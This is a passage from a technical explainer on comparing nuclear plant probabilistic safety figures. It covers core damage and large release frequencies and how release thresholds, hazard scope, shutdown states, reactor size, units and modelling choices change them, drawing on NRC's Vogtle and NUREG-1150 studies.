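| Containment intact | 6×10⁻⁶ | Negligible | Negligible | – |

The plant's LERF is 2×10⁻⁷. Its LRF is 1.2×10⁻⁶ with a threshold of 100 TBq and 4.2×10⁻⁶ with a threshold of 10 TBq, so the highest figure is 21 times the lowest for the same plant.

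Whether the plant passes also depends on the definition. Under Korea's objectives for existing plants, it would comfortably meet the LERF objective of 10⁻⁵ but miss the caesium objective of 10⁻⁶. With a cut-off at 24 hours, only the bypass would count, and the plant would meet both.

Lowering the threshold to 10 TBq adds to the LRF all the accidents in which the filtered vent worked as intended. The filter would not reduce that LRF, because releases through an unfiltered vent would also exceed 10 TBq. With a threshold of 100 TBq, the filter keeps those accidents out of the LRF. A comparison of plants with and without filtered vents should therefore include releases both above and below the threshold.

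### Reactor size

A threshold of 100 TBq is 0.1 per cent of the caesium-137 in the 1,800-megawatt core that Kim and Kim describe, 0.03 per cent of that in the invented core and 0.021 per cent of that in the EPR's. The EPR has 2.5 times the power of the 1,800-megawatt reactor but almost five times the caesium-137. Caesium-137 decays slowly, so the amount in the fuel grows with the energy the fuel has produced, and a reactor that keeps its fuel in for longer holds more caesium-137 per megawatt.

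Scaling down from those two published cores gives 14,000 to 26,000 TBq of caesium for a small reactor of 250 thermal megawatts, so 100 TBq is 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of the caesium in its core. An accident that released 0.1 per cent of the caesium would count as large at an EPR, where that is around 470 TBq, but not at the small reactor, where it is at most 26 TBq.

The small reactor can therefore report a lower LRF even if its containment performs no better. The lower figure is fair for its neighbours, because their exposure depends on the activity released, not the fraction of the core. Release fractions are better for comparing how well the containments work. If the threshold were 0.1 per cent of each reactor's own core inventory, the EPR's limit would rise to about 470 TBq and the small reactor's would fall to between 14 and 26 TBq.

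### What a reader can do with a headline number

Often a company publishes a single figure, such as "LRF below 10⁻⁷", and nothing about the categories behind it. Without the categories, nobody can convert that figure exactly to another definition. It can still serve as a bound. For one plant and one scope, the frequencies have a fixed order:

CDF ≥ containment failure frequency ≥ LRF above a low threshold ≥ LRF above a high threshold ≥ LERF above the high threshold

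The order holds if an intact containment leaks less than the low threshold and the analysts count deliberate venting as a containment failure. The EPR easily meets the leakage condition for thresholds of 10 TBq and above. EDF and AREVA themselves used the first and simplest of these bounds. The total frequency of fuel damage was 7.11×10⁻⁷, which is below 10⁻⁶, so any release frequency had to be below 10⁻⁶ too.

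If a Japanese plant reports a containment failure frequency of 2×10⁻⁶ and a Finnish plant reports an LRF of 3×10⁻⁶ for releases above 100 TBq, the Japanese plant has the lower LRF, because its LRF cannot exceed its containment failure frequency. If the Japanese figure were 4×10⁻⁶, the comparison would be inconclusive.

Multiplying by a typical ratio is not a safe way to convert between LERF and LRF, because the ratio can change even for a single plant, depending on its weaknesses. The EPR's published LRF is 1.9 times its LERF. When EDF and AREVA assumed that the containment's spray and heat removal system was unavailable, the LRF nearly tripled while the LERF rose by 5 per cent, and the ratio became 4.8. When they assumed instead that operators could not lower the pressure in the reactor, the LERF more than doubled and the ratio fell to 1.5.

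There is no fixed factor for converting between iodine and caesium releases either. Fukushima released about 12 times as much iodine-131 as caesium-137, but in the EPR's categories the ratio runs from below 1 for the fuel pool to about 580 for a late rupture with working sprays. The ratio is high for the late rupture because caesium travels mostly as particles, which settle or wash out of the air inside the containment over several days, while some of the iodine forms a gas that does neither. It is low for the fuel pool because much of the iodine there has already decayed.

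Becquerels are a poor guide to dose when releases are small. Kioseyian and colleagues compared the two for about 50,000 release categories from French 900 MWe reactors, converting each release to an equivalent amount of iodine-131, as the international scale for rating nuclear accidents does. The two measures agreed well for large releases. Below about 2,000 TBq of iodine equivalent, some accidents at level 4 of the scale gave a dose of around 100 millisieverts two kilometres away, while some at level 5 gave about 2 millisieverts. One reason is that the scale ignores xenon and krypton, which can dominate the dose from the passing cloud when little else escapes.

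A threshold is easier to convert than a frequency. A reader can estimate a reactor's caesium inventory by scaling from a known core by thermal power, then convert 0.1 per cent into becquerels or 100 TBq into a percentage. The two published cores differ by a factor of 1.9 in caesium per megawatt, so the result may be off by about that much. The conversion shows whether two thresholds are close, but not how many accidents would have releases between them.

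The headline frequency may also be a median. For the EPR, the median LRF is 3.9×10⁻⁸, about half the published point estimate. Two companies could report frequencies that differ by a factor of two for identical plants if one gives a median and the other a point estimate or mean.

A curve of frequency against release size is the most useful thing to ask for, and analysts can produce it from the release categories they already have. EDF and AREVA published such curves for iodine-131, caesium-137 and strontium-90. Readers can look up the frequency of releases above any threshold on such a curve, and need the categories only to find out which of those releases are early.

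## Checking which hazards, operating states and units are included

Two correct analyses of the same plant can use the same definition of core damage and still produce CDFs several times apart, because they cover different accidents. One may count only equipment failures and operator errors while the reactor is running, while the other also counts fires, earthquakes and accidents during refuelling. A reader therefore has to check which hazards, operating states and fuel locations each CDF includes, and then compare the units.

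An invented plant shows how much this matters. While it runs, its CDF is 1×10⁻⁵ from internal events, 2×10⁻⁵ from fires and 5×10⁻⁶ from earthquakes, each per year at power. It is at power 90 per cent of the time. Accidents during shutdown add 3×10⁻⁶ per calendar year. The full CDF is then:

0.9 × (1×10⁻⁵ + 2×10⁻⁵ + 5×10⁻⁶) + 3×10⁻⁶ = 3.45×10⁻⁵ per calendar year

| What the analyst counts | Per year at power | Per calendar year |
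|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 9.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Internal events, fires and earthquakes | 3.5×10⁻⁵ | 3.15×10⁻⁵ |
| The same, plus shutdown | – | 3.45×10⁻⁵ |

All five figures are correct, and the owner could publish any of them as "the core damage frequency". The highest is nearly four times the lowest. The shutdown figure has different units from the 3.5×10⁻⁵ figure, so adding them directly would give 3.8×10⁻⁵, which is wrong by about 10 per cent.

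### Hazards

Internal events are equipment failures, pipe breaks and operator errors. Analysts usually count loss of grid power as an internal event, even when the cause lies outside the plant. Internal floods start with a burst pipe or tank, and internal fires often start in electrical equipment. External hazards include earthquakes, high winds and floods from rivers or the sea. Fires and earthquakes can contribute a lot to CDF because one event can disable several systems that would rarely fail together by chance.

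NRC has published a detailed breakdown of risk by hazard for the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It chose the plant's two older reactors, both pressurised-water reactors, after the operator volunteered the site. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk from one reactor at power, first as the reactor was in 2012 and then with equipment added since. They express the risk per reactor-critical-year, a year of operation with the chain reaction running.

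| Vogtle, one reactor at power | CDF, 2012 | CDF, later equipment | LERF, 2012 | LERF, later equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 6.5×10⁻⁵ | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 9.3×10⁻⁷ | 5.7×10⁻⁷ |
| Internal fires | 6.1×10⁻⁵ | 5.3×10⁻⁵ | 5.5×10⁻⁷ | 4.9×10⁻⁷ |
| Earthquakes | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 8.5×10⁻⁶ | 2.3×10⁻⁷ | 2.0×10⁻⁷ |
| High winds | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | 4.8×10⁻⁶ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 7.0×10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | **1.5×10⁻⁴** | **9.3×10⁻⁵** | **1.9×10⁻⁶** | **1.3×10⁻⁶** |

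For the 2012 plant, internal events and floods make up less than half of the CDF. Their combined frequency is below NRC's guideline of 10⁻⁴, but the total is above it. The total is also higher than any of the 61 operators' estimates that Siu and colleagues collected. This doesn't show that Vogtle is the riskiest plant in the country, because NRC replaced some of the operator's information with its own assumptions and methods. NRC also says the study will not be the sole basis for any decision about the plant.

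Hazard labels have changed over time. *Procedures for the External Event Core Damage Frequency Analyses for NUREG-1150* (Bohn and Lambright, 1990) used "external events" for earthquakes, fires and floods together, so a fire in a plant's own cable room was an external event. NRC's 1990 study of five American plants used these methods, but only Surry and Peach Bottom had received an external event analysis by then, so the totals for those two plants differ in scope from the totals for the other three.

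There is no row for river flooding at Vogtle because the analysts screened it out with the other remaining hazards, which is normal practice. Bohn and Lambright first dropped hazards that could not occur at the site and those that the plant's design analysis already covered. They then dropped any that would add much less to CDF than internal events did.

Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), of the reactor vendor Westinghouse, write that analysts at older plants typically screened out external hazards that contributed less than 10⁻⁶ per year. At Vogtle, a hazard just under that threshold would add less than 1 per cent to the 2012 total. Newer plants have CDFs from internal events at least ten times lower, so the same threshold can exclude most of the risk. For example, EDF and AREVA's total for the UK EPR was 7.11×10⁻⁷ per year, so a single hazard screened out at 9×10⁻⁷ per year would exceed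 that total.

### Low power and shutdown

During refuelling the fuel still needs cooling, but operators take pumps and generators out of service for maintenance. NRC's 1990 study of five plants covered only operation at power. NRC later sponsored studies of some low-power and shutdown states at Grand Gulf and Surry and published them in 1995.

Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, estimated a shutdown CDF of 1.3×10⁻⁵ per calendar year from internal events at Vogtle, as the plant was in 2012. Loss of grid power accounts for nearly 70 per cent of it. Mid-loop operation, when operators lower the water to about the middle of the main coolant pipes, also contributes. If cooling stops then, the water soon boils and operators have little time to respond. CDF is highest in the states where a deep pool of water covers the open reactor. Accidents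 develop slowly then, but these states last a long time and much of the backup equipment is out for maintenance.

The shutdown figure is small next to 1.5×10⁻⁴ partly because it covers only a small part of the year. If the reactor is shut down 10 per cent of the time, 1.3×10⁻⁵ per calendar year is 1.3×10⁻⁴ per year spent shut down, which is twice the rate from internal events and floods at power.

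Leaving out shutdown understates LERF more than CDF. With the same 10 per cent assumption, shutdown accounts for about 9 per cent of the CDF in the two Vogtle studies combined, but 24 per cent of the LERF. About 4 per cent of shutdown core damage leads to a large early release, compared with about 1 per cent at power, partly because the containment may be open when a shutdown accident begins.

Even these combined figures are incomplete, because NRC did not estimate the shutdown risk from fires, earthquakes or winds. NRC still calls the project "full-scope", so readers can't rely on that phrase alone to tell them what is included. The choice of proxy for core damage can also matter more at shutdown than at power.

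### Fuel outside the reactor

Used fuel needs cooling for years after it leaves the reactor, and plants keep it in deep pools of water. *Spent Fuel Pool PSA* (2024), a separate study by the South African utility Eskom, covers accidents including loss of pool cooling, a broken pipe that drains the pool, water diverted through the wrong valves, and loss of power. None of these accidents damages a reactor core, so a strict CDF excludes them.

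This exclusion matters most during refuelling, when operators at many plants move the whole core into the pool. CDF is then zero, although the fuel still needs cooling. Wood and colleagues note that a plant could reduce the CDF from mid-loop operation by waiting until the fuel is out of the reactor. That would remove a real danger but move some of the risk to the pool, so the drop in CDF would overstate the reduction in total risk.

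Some analysts outside the United States instead report a fuel damage frequency, which counts damage to fuel in either the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. EDF and AREVA report such a total for the UK EPR. The pool accounts for only 0.4 per cent of it, so the EPR's CDF and fuel damage frequency are almost identical, even though the pool dominates the plant's expected caesium release. Some analysts use the term only for shutdown or only for the pool, so a reader has to check what it covers.

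NRC (2025) lists separate Vogtle reports on the spent fuel pools, the dry casks that hold older fuel, and the whole site. The table of Vogtle results above covers only the reactor.

### How long the analysis follows an accident

Analysts conventionally follow an accident for 24 hours after the initiating event. If equipment keeps the core cool for that long and the plant is stable, they count the outcome as safe. If the plant is not yet stable, careful analysts follow the accident for longer. A simple 24-hour cut-off would miss slow accidents such as the simulated tube rupture at Surry, which reached core damage only after 37.9 hours.

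The period also affects how likely equipment is to fail. Suppose a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any hour. It has about a 0.24 per cent chance of stopping over 24 hours and about 0.72 per cent over 72 hours. If two such pumps fail independently and cannot be repaired, the chance that both stop is about nine times as high over the longer period.

The effect on release frequencies at Vogtle is large. Sancaktar and colleagues followed accidents for seven days and gave operators almost no credit for late measures such as venting the containment. With the later equipment, LRF was 6.7×10⁻⁵, about 72 per cent of CDF. When they followed accidents for only about two days, LRF fell to between 18 and 34 per cent of CDF, depending on the hazard. The LRF for all hazards would then be between 1.7×10⁻⁵ and 3.2×10⁻⁵.

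Neither period is obviously right. In seven days, operators would probably get help from outside, so giving them almost no credit overstates the risk. But stopping at two days assumes that every later containment failure will be prevented. In a sensitivity study of shutdown accidents, Wood and colleagues kept the long period but assumed that each of three kinds of late recovery action would fail one time in ten, which reduced LRF by 56 per cent. Modelling the recovery seems more defensible than stopping at two days, because readers can dispute the one-in-ten assumption directly.

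### Portable equipment added after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accidents, the NRC ordered American operators to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. The industry's response, called FLEX, relies on portable pumps and generators that staff can connect to the plant. Counting this equipment can change a CDF as much as leaving out a hazard.

In the Vogtle study, the later equipment reduced the total CDF at power by 38 per cent. The reduction was 66 per cent for high winds and 58 per cent for internal events and floods, but only 23 per cent for earthquakes and 13 per cent for fires. The equipment helps most when the plant loses power or the water system that cools its safety equipment, and these accidents dominate the first two groups. The analysts also assumed that staff would be less likely to connect the equipment successfully after an earthquake or fire. An owner who published only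 the result for internal events would therefore report a much bigger reduction than the plant achieved overall.

FLEX does not account for all of the 38 per cent, because the later case also includes new seals that limit leaks from the main coolant pumps and the chance that operators keep a steam-driven pump running without electrical power.

For the shutdown analysis, Wood and colleagues used expert judgement to give FLEX a 0.3 probability of failure, and they used the same value for the steam-driven pump. Crediting both cut shutdown CDF by 49 per cent from the 1.3×10⁻⁵ calculated without them. Raising both failure probabilities to 0.5 would reduce the cut to 37 per cent, leaving a CDF of about 8×10⁻⁶, and assuming perfect reliability would increase it to 66 per cent, leaving about 4×10⁻⁶. Shutdown CDFs will probably differ less between two analyses that both credit FLEX than between one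 that does and one that doesn't.

### Which year, and how many reactors

A frequency per year at power measures how dangerous it is to run the plant, while a frequency per calendar year measures the risk its neighbours face over the year. If Vogtle runs 90 per cent of the time, its 2012 CDF is 0.9 × 1.5×10⁻⁴ + 1.3×10⁻⁵, or about 1.5×10⁻⁴ per calendar year. This is close to the at-power figure only because the 10 per cent reduction and the added shutdown accidents nearly cancel. With the later equipment, the CDF is about 9.0×10⁻⁵ per calendar year.

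Converting a core damage frequency (CDF) from per year at power to per calendar year, without adding shutdown accidents, makes a plant look safer the less it runs. Two plants may each have a CDF of 1×10⁻⁵ per year at power. If one runs 92 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, their at-power CDFs are 9.2×10⁻⁶ and 7.0×10⁻⁶ per calendar year. The second plant may not be safer, because it spends more time in shutdown states, which the figure leaves out.

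The frequency may also refer to one reactor or to a whole site. Adding the CDFs of two reactors counts accidents that damage both of them twice. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, give the correction for a site with two reactors:

site CDF = CDF₁ + CDF₂ − frequency of damage to both

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, estimate the frequency of core damage to both of Vogtle's two older reactors at 1.3×10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year, with earthquakes accounting for more than half. They give the CDF of one reactor as 1.25×10⁻⁴, lower than the 2023 total of 1.5×10⁻⁴. The site CDF would be about 2.4×10⁻⁴ with their figure and 2.9×10⁻⁴ with the earlier one, in both cases about 1.9 times the CDF of one reactor. The study does not cover the site's two newer reactors.

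### Whether to add the hazards together

Some analysts object to adding the frequencies for all hazards into a single total. Estimates for internal events draw on decades of records of pump failures and lost grid connections, but estimates for severe earthquakes depend on ground motion that nobody has recorded at the site. Analysts also often make pessimistic simplifications in fire and earthquake models. Adding these weaker estimates to better-supported ones could produce a total that looks more precise than it is and lead an owner to spend money on the wrong hazard.

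Results for Vogtle partly support this objection. The operator's earthquake analysis, Southern Nuclear's *10 CFR 50.54(f) NTIF 2.1 Seismic PRA Submittal* (2017), reports a CDF of 2.8×10⁻⁶ per year, a quarter of NRC's 1.1×10⁻⁵ for the 2012 plant. But the operator's large early release frequency is higher than NRC's, at 3.3×10⁻⁷ per year compared with 2.3×10⁻⁷.

NRC's release figures for earthquakes also break the rule that LRF cannot exceed CDF. For the 2012 plant, LRF is 1.2×10⁻⁵ and CDF is 1.1×10⁻⁵. Sancaktar and colleagues explain that their release model inflates frequencies when many components are very likely to fail, as in a strong earthquake.

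The case for adding the hazards together is stronger, at least for CDF at Vogtle. Leaving a hazard out treats its frequency as zero, which is almost certainly further from the truth than a rough estimate. Replacing NRC's earthquake figure with the operator's would lower the total for the 2012 plant by only about 5 per cent, while leaving out fires would lower it by 41 per cent. NRC also intends the guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174 to be compared with an assessment that covers internal events, external hazards and shutdown, so a partial figure can make a plant appear to meet a guideline that it misses.

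Mean frequencies can be added correctly however wide their uncertainty ranges are, but medians cannot. Pessimistic estimates are a more serious problem because they make the total pessimistic too. If the fire estimate is deliberately high, the total is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, and it should not be ranked against another plant's best estimate. For a new design with few internal failures, an uncertain earthquake estimate may make up most of the total, which makes the objection to adding the frequencies stronger than it is at Vogtle.

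Hazards can also occur together, as when a storm brings high winds and flooding, and an analyst must include the combination without counting it twice. A working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency held a workshop on combined hazards. Dang, Röwekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that existing methods can handle them, although the number of extra accident sequences is sometimes hard to manage.

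The best practice is to publish the total frequency together with the contributions that make it up. Readers who distrust the earthquake estimate can then subtract it from both plants' totals before comparing them.

### What a published figure has to state

To check the scope of a frequency, a reader needs the following:

- the hazards it includes, and any that the analysts screened out, with the threshold they used;
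- the operating states covered for each hazard, since a study may include fires at power but not during shutdown;
- whether it counts fuel in the reactor, the pool or both;
- how long the analysts followed each accident, for core damage and for releases separately;
- the date of the plant design they modelled, and how much credit they gave to portable equipment;
- whether the year is a calendar year or a year at power, with the share of time at power;
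- whether it applies to one reactor or the whole site;
- a subtotal for each hazard and operating state.

The date of a PSA matters partly because its scope and detail can change between editions. Dang and colleagues found that PSAs in the 22 countries and territories they surveyed had become broader and more detailed by 2024. A plant's reported CDF may therefore rise from one edition to the next even if the plant has become safer.

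The American vendor GE Vernova gives much of this information in its safety documents for a British design review. Its core damage analysis covers internal events in all operating modes, but covers fires, internal floods, earthquakes, high winds and dropped heavy loads only at full power. The release analysis covers internal events at full power and some of the hazards, and a separate study covers the spent fuel pool. Dividing the release frequency by the total core damage frequency would therefore understate the share of accidents that lead to a release, because the core damage frequency includes shutdown accidents that the release analysis leaves out.

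When two figures differ in scope and both come with subtotals, the reader can compare the subtotals for the scope they share. Without subtotals, the narrower figure still gives a lower limit on that plant's total. If one plant reports 4×10⁻⁵ for internal events alone and another reports 3×10⁻⁵ for all hazards, in the same unit and for the same operating states, the first plant has the higher estimated total. If the first plant's figure were 2×10⁻⁵, adding fires and earthquakes could leave its total above or below the second plant's.

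## Separating differences between plants from differences between models

Suppose two pressurised-water reactors report CDFs of 2×10⁻⁵ and 6×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Both analysts used 2,200 °F as their proxy for core damage, and both covered the same hazards and operating states. The second reactor may be three times as likely to suffer core damage, or its analyst may have made more pessimistic assumptions. Often both explanations are partly true, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the gap comes from each.

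### Features of the plant

NRC's 1990 study of five American plants (NUREG-1150) helps separate differences between plants from differences between models because NRC's contractors analysed all five with broadly similar methods. In the chapter that compares the results, *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage*, the two boiling-water reactors have much lower CDFs from internal events than the three pressurised-water reactors. The accidents that dominate CDF also differ from plant to plant, and NRC traces many of these differences to particular equipment.

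| Plant | Type | Largest contributor to CDF | A feature that shapes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | Pressurised water | Loss of all AC power | It can borrow injection pumps from the reactor next door |
| Sequoyah | Pressurised water | Coolant leaks | Operators must partly switch the pumps to a new water source by hand |
| Zion | Pressurised water | Loss of cooling water to pumps | Redundant cooling pumps feed one shared pipe |
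| Peach Bottom | Boiling water | Loss of all AC power | Any one of four diesel generators can supply both reactors |
| Grand Gulf | Boiling water | Loss of all AC power | It has a third diesel generator of a different design |

Boiling-water reactors have more ways to put water into the core than pressurised-water reactors. Most have two high-pressure and two low-pressure injection systems, and operators can often use other pumps, including fire pumps. A pressurised-water reactor usually has one system of each kind. Each system contains several trains, and a train is a set of pumps, valves and power supplies that can do the job alone. NRC warns against concluding that all boiling-water reactors have lower CDFs, because one with unreliable emergency power could lose all AC power more often than a pressurised-water reactor with a reliable supply.

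Counting trains overstates the protection if they all depend on the same support system, such as cooling water, electric power or ventilation. Peach Bottom's generators need cooling water, and if certain combinations of them fail, the water stops and the remaining generators fail too. At Zion, loss of cooling water disabled the high-pressure injection pumps and left the reactor coolant pump seals without cooling, so one failure could start a leak and remove the means of replacing the lost water. A fire in Surry's emergency switchgear room could have a similar effect by damaging the cables of both sets of pumps, even if nothing else failed.

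The type of containment mainly affects LERF, but at a boiling-water reactor it can affect CDF too. High pressure inside Peach Bottom's containment can stop some of the pumps that cool the core, and a rupture can fill the surrounding building with steam and ruin equipment there. In many accidents, operators can prevent this by venting the containment through a steel pipe. Some similar plants could vent only through ducts, which could let steam into the building. At Grand Gulf, steam from a ruptured containment would not reach the building that houses the safety systems.

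The site determines how strong earthquakes may be, how reliable the grid is, whether there is a second reactor whose equipment can be shared and, for LERF, how long an evacuation takes.

### Choices in the model

Two analysts who agree on every detail of a plant's design can still calculate different CDFs because they may estimate different failure rates for its equipment and operators.

**Failure data.** An analyst can estimate how often equipment fails from an industry average, the plant's own records or a mixture of the two. NRC used Peach Bottom's records, in which the diesel generators were about ten times as reliable as at an average plant. It called this the most significant factor in the plant's low frequency of losing all AC power. When an analyst mixes the two sources, the estimate depends on how much weight the average gets. Suppose the industry average is 2 failures in 100 starts,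 and a plant's generators have started 50 times without failing. The estimate is 1 failure in 100 starts if the average gets as much weight as 50 starts, and 1.8 in 100 if it gets as much weight as 500.

**Common-cause failure.** In the invented example of two diesel generators, one shared cause more than tripled the chance of losing both. The effect grows with the number of generators. If a plant has three, and each fails to start 2 times in 100, the chance of losing all of them is 8×10⁻⁶ without a shared cause. With a shared cause that disables all three 1 time in 1,000, the chance is 1.0×10⁻³, more than a hundred times higher. NRC's analysts left out shared causes that would affect all three generators at Grand Gulf, because the third has a different design and location. That is reasonable, but a more cautious analyst could include them and get a much higher CDF for the same plant.

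**Human error.** At Sequoyah, even a small coolant leak starts the containment sprays, which drain the tank that supplies the injection pumps. Operators then have to switch the pumps, partly by hand, to water that has collected in the containment. The manual step is a feature of the plant, but the analyst has to estimate how often a crew under stress gets it wrong. If such leaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, an error probability of 1 in 100 adds 10⁻⁵ to CDF, and 1 in 1,000 adds 10⁻⁶.

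An analyst whose success criteria require two pumps will count more sequences as core damage than an analyst who requires only one in the same situation. The NRC's models carried over such inconsistencies from the operators' PSAs.

**Pump seals.** Reactor coolant pumps drive water through the core of a pressurised-water reactor, and a supply of cool water protects the seals around their shafts. If it stops, the seals may fail and leak. During a loss of all AC power, operators of many of these reactors cannot replace the lost water, so a leak leaves them less time to restore power. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full PSA of American plants, largely overlooked this accident. When NRC included it in 1990, its estimate of how often small leaks start at Surry rose tenfold.

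The software discards any combination of failures whose frequency is below a cut-off, because a large model can generate millions of them. If it discards 10,000 combinations with an average frequency of 5×10⁻¹¹, the missing total is 5×10⁻⁷. That is 1 per cent of a CDF of 5×10⁻⁵, but it equals the CDF of a new design at 5×10⁻⁷. ASME and ANS suggest lowering the cut-off tenfold at a time until the last step changes CDF by less than 5 per cent. A vendor that publishes a very low CDF should be able to show the results of this test.

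Time and money also affect the model. Siu and colleagues explain that analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions and refine only the scenarios that seem important. Two PSAs may therefore contain pessimistic assumptions about different accidents, depending on where each team stopped refining.

NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the 1990 study, covers common-cause failure, human error and pump seals among the main sources of uncertainty. NRC notes that an uncertain event may matter a great deal near the top of the uncertainty range and hardly affect the mean. Two PSAs that model such an event differently can therefore have the same mean CDF but different estimates of how high the CDF could plausibly be.

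### Mean, median and point estimate

An analyst who is unsure of the inputs gets a range of possible CDFs. In most PSAs the range is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of CDF follows a bell curve. If the 5th and 95th percentiles are available, a reader can convert the median into the mean:

σ = ln(CDF₉₅ / CDF₅) / 3.29

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose frequency has a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The median is 1.0×10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7×10⁻⁵, a larger ratio than the factor of two between the EPR's median LRF and its point estimate. Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses means, while the 1975 study reported medians.

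A small chance of a very high frequency can pull the mean far above most of the plausible values. The ranges for earthquake-caused CDF at Peach Bottom and Surry are very wide, and NRC noted that most of the probability was well below the mean. Two plants can have the same median CDF but quite different means if one plant's CDF is less well understood, and the larger mean then partly reflects that uncertainty.

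Many owners publish a point estimate, calculated by running the model once with each input at its mean. The result matches the true mean only if the inputs are independent. Two valves of the same type share one uncertain failure probability, so if one is worse than the analyst thought, the other is too. Suppose the mean probability is 10⁻³ and its 95th percentile is 100 times its 5th. The point estimate for both valves failing is 10⁻⁶, but the true mean is about 7×10⁻⁶ if the uncertainty is lognormal. Pairs of similar valves often separate the reactor from low-pressure pipes outside the containment, so this error can affect LERF more than CDF.

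### The spread in the American plant examinations

Individual plant examinations are the PSAs that operators carried out after NRC's 1988 request. They form a large sample with the same nominal scope (internal events and internal floods at full power), but many different teams of analysts produced them. Camp, Dingman and colleagues reviewed 75 submissions covering 108 reactors in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*.

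Boiling-water reactors again had lower CDFs on average than pressurised-water reactors, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. Apart from a few outliers, the boiling-water reactors' CDFs were within about a factor of ten of one another. Among pressurised-water reactors, Westinghouse designs with three steam generator circuits generally had the highest CDFs and Babcock & Wilcox designs the lowest. The average CDFs of those two groups differed by only about as much as CDFs varied within each group, so a reactor's vendor is a poor predictor of its CDF.

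Camp and colleagues attribute the spread to plant design, mainly support systems, and to modelling assumptions and data, including estimates of human error. NRC's own summary, *Individual Plant Examination Program* (1997), which engineers cite as NUREG-1560, also considers methods and assumptions when it explains why similar plants had different results. Neither source gives a single percentage for the share due to modelling, and it would be hard to calculate one, because design and modelling are often entangled:

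- Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants had fewer accidents involving pump seal leaks. Most use a seal that the industry believes is less prone to damage, so their advantage is only as real as that belief.
- Some of the oldest boiling-water reactors have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor without a steam-driven pump. Their analysts calculated fewer core damage accidents from loss of all AC power, but some ignored leaks from recirculation pump seals, which would defeat the condensers.
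- Analysts of the newest boiling-water reactors included ways for a steam-driven cooling pump to fail that other analysts mostly left out. This partly explains why those reactors had higher frequencies of core damage from loss of AC power.

In the last two cases, an older plant looks better partly because its analyst considered fewer failures.

### The same plant under different models

Near-identical plants allow a stricter test. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) compared several for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of NRC. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share a standard design, yet the owners' studies found some events 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. Watts Bar's calculated accident frequency was at first about 13 times that of Sequoyah, a sister plant with the same owner, but the ratio fell to two after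 recalculation.

Unless the owner made large changes to the plant between the two calculations, the Watts Bar case is strong evidence that modelling can change a ratio between plants by a factor of six or more. The Callaway figures are weaker evidence about total CDF, because estimates for single events vary more than totals do. An analyst who is pessimistic about one event may be optimistic about another. Lochbaum also cites Indian Point 3 in New York, whose CDF was more than 25 per cent above that of its neighbour, Indian Point 2, but a gap that small needs no special explanation. He blamed the inconsistencies on the lack of minimum standards, and he had a point, since ASME did not publish its first PSA standard until 2002.

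Successive PSAs of one plant are harder to interpret because both the plant and the model change. The estimated CDFs from internal events at Surry and Peach Bottom were lower in 1990 than in 1975, and fell more clearly at Peach Bottom. Surry's owner had connected safety systems between its two reactors, which lowered the estimate, but accounting for the newly recognised seal leaks raised it. At Peach Bottom, operators could now vent the containment, and better simulations showed lower reactor power in accidents where the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. The ranges from the two studies still overlapped a good deal at both plants.

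National totals also reflect changes in both plants and models. The plant examinations of the 1990s and the companion studies of external events from the same decade put the total frequency for the American fleet at about one core damage accident in 100 years. The more recent estimates that Siu and colleagues collected give about one in 200 years. Siu and colleagues credit both safer plants and better models but do not estimate how much each contributed. An owner could separate the two effects for a single plant by running the old design in the new model.

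The earthquake analyses for Surry and Peach Bottom come closest to a controlled experiment, because NRC calculated each plant's earthquake CDF twice, once with ground-motion estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and once with EPRI's. For Surry, NRC said the difference between the two means, or the two medians, was not very meaningful because both ranges were so wide.

NRC uses a standard approach to the sequences that follow each initiating event in its own plant models, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which removes some of the differences between operators' methods. Earlier, after the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained in 1991 that NRC staff used PSAs unevenly and inconsistently, a working group proposed representative models for each class of reactor, according to NRC's *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994).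 Spanish analysts have since compared the SPAR models with their own operators' PSAs to find important differences.

When NRC's model and an operator's model give different CDFs, NRC's figure is not necessarily right. Idaho National Laboratory describes joint work by NRC and EPRI on the technical issues that most influence CDF in the SPAR models and in operators' models. The earlier work covered failures of support systems that start an accident, and loss of grid power. Disagreements can still be large, as at Vogtle, where NRC's earthquake CDF was four times the operator's. NRC says it is not appropriate to use its Vogtle reports to assess that plant's risk. A standardised model is therefore better for comparing plants than for estimating the risk from any one of them.

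In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, tested analysts more directly by giving teams from several countries the same system to analyse. The exercises covered the reliability of a backup feedwater system, common-cause failures and human error. In the human error exercise, 15 teams analysed a routine test and an operating disturbance at a German plant. Their estimates for the same actions differed by orders of magnitude, even between teams that used the same method. In a later American study, several teams predicted how crews would perform in a plant simulator, and teams using the same method again reached different results.

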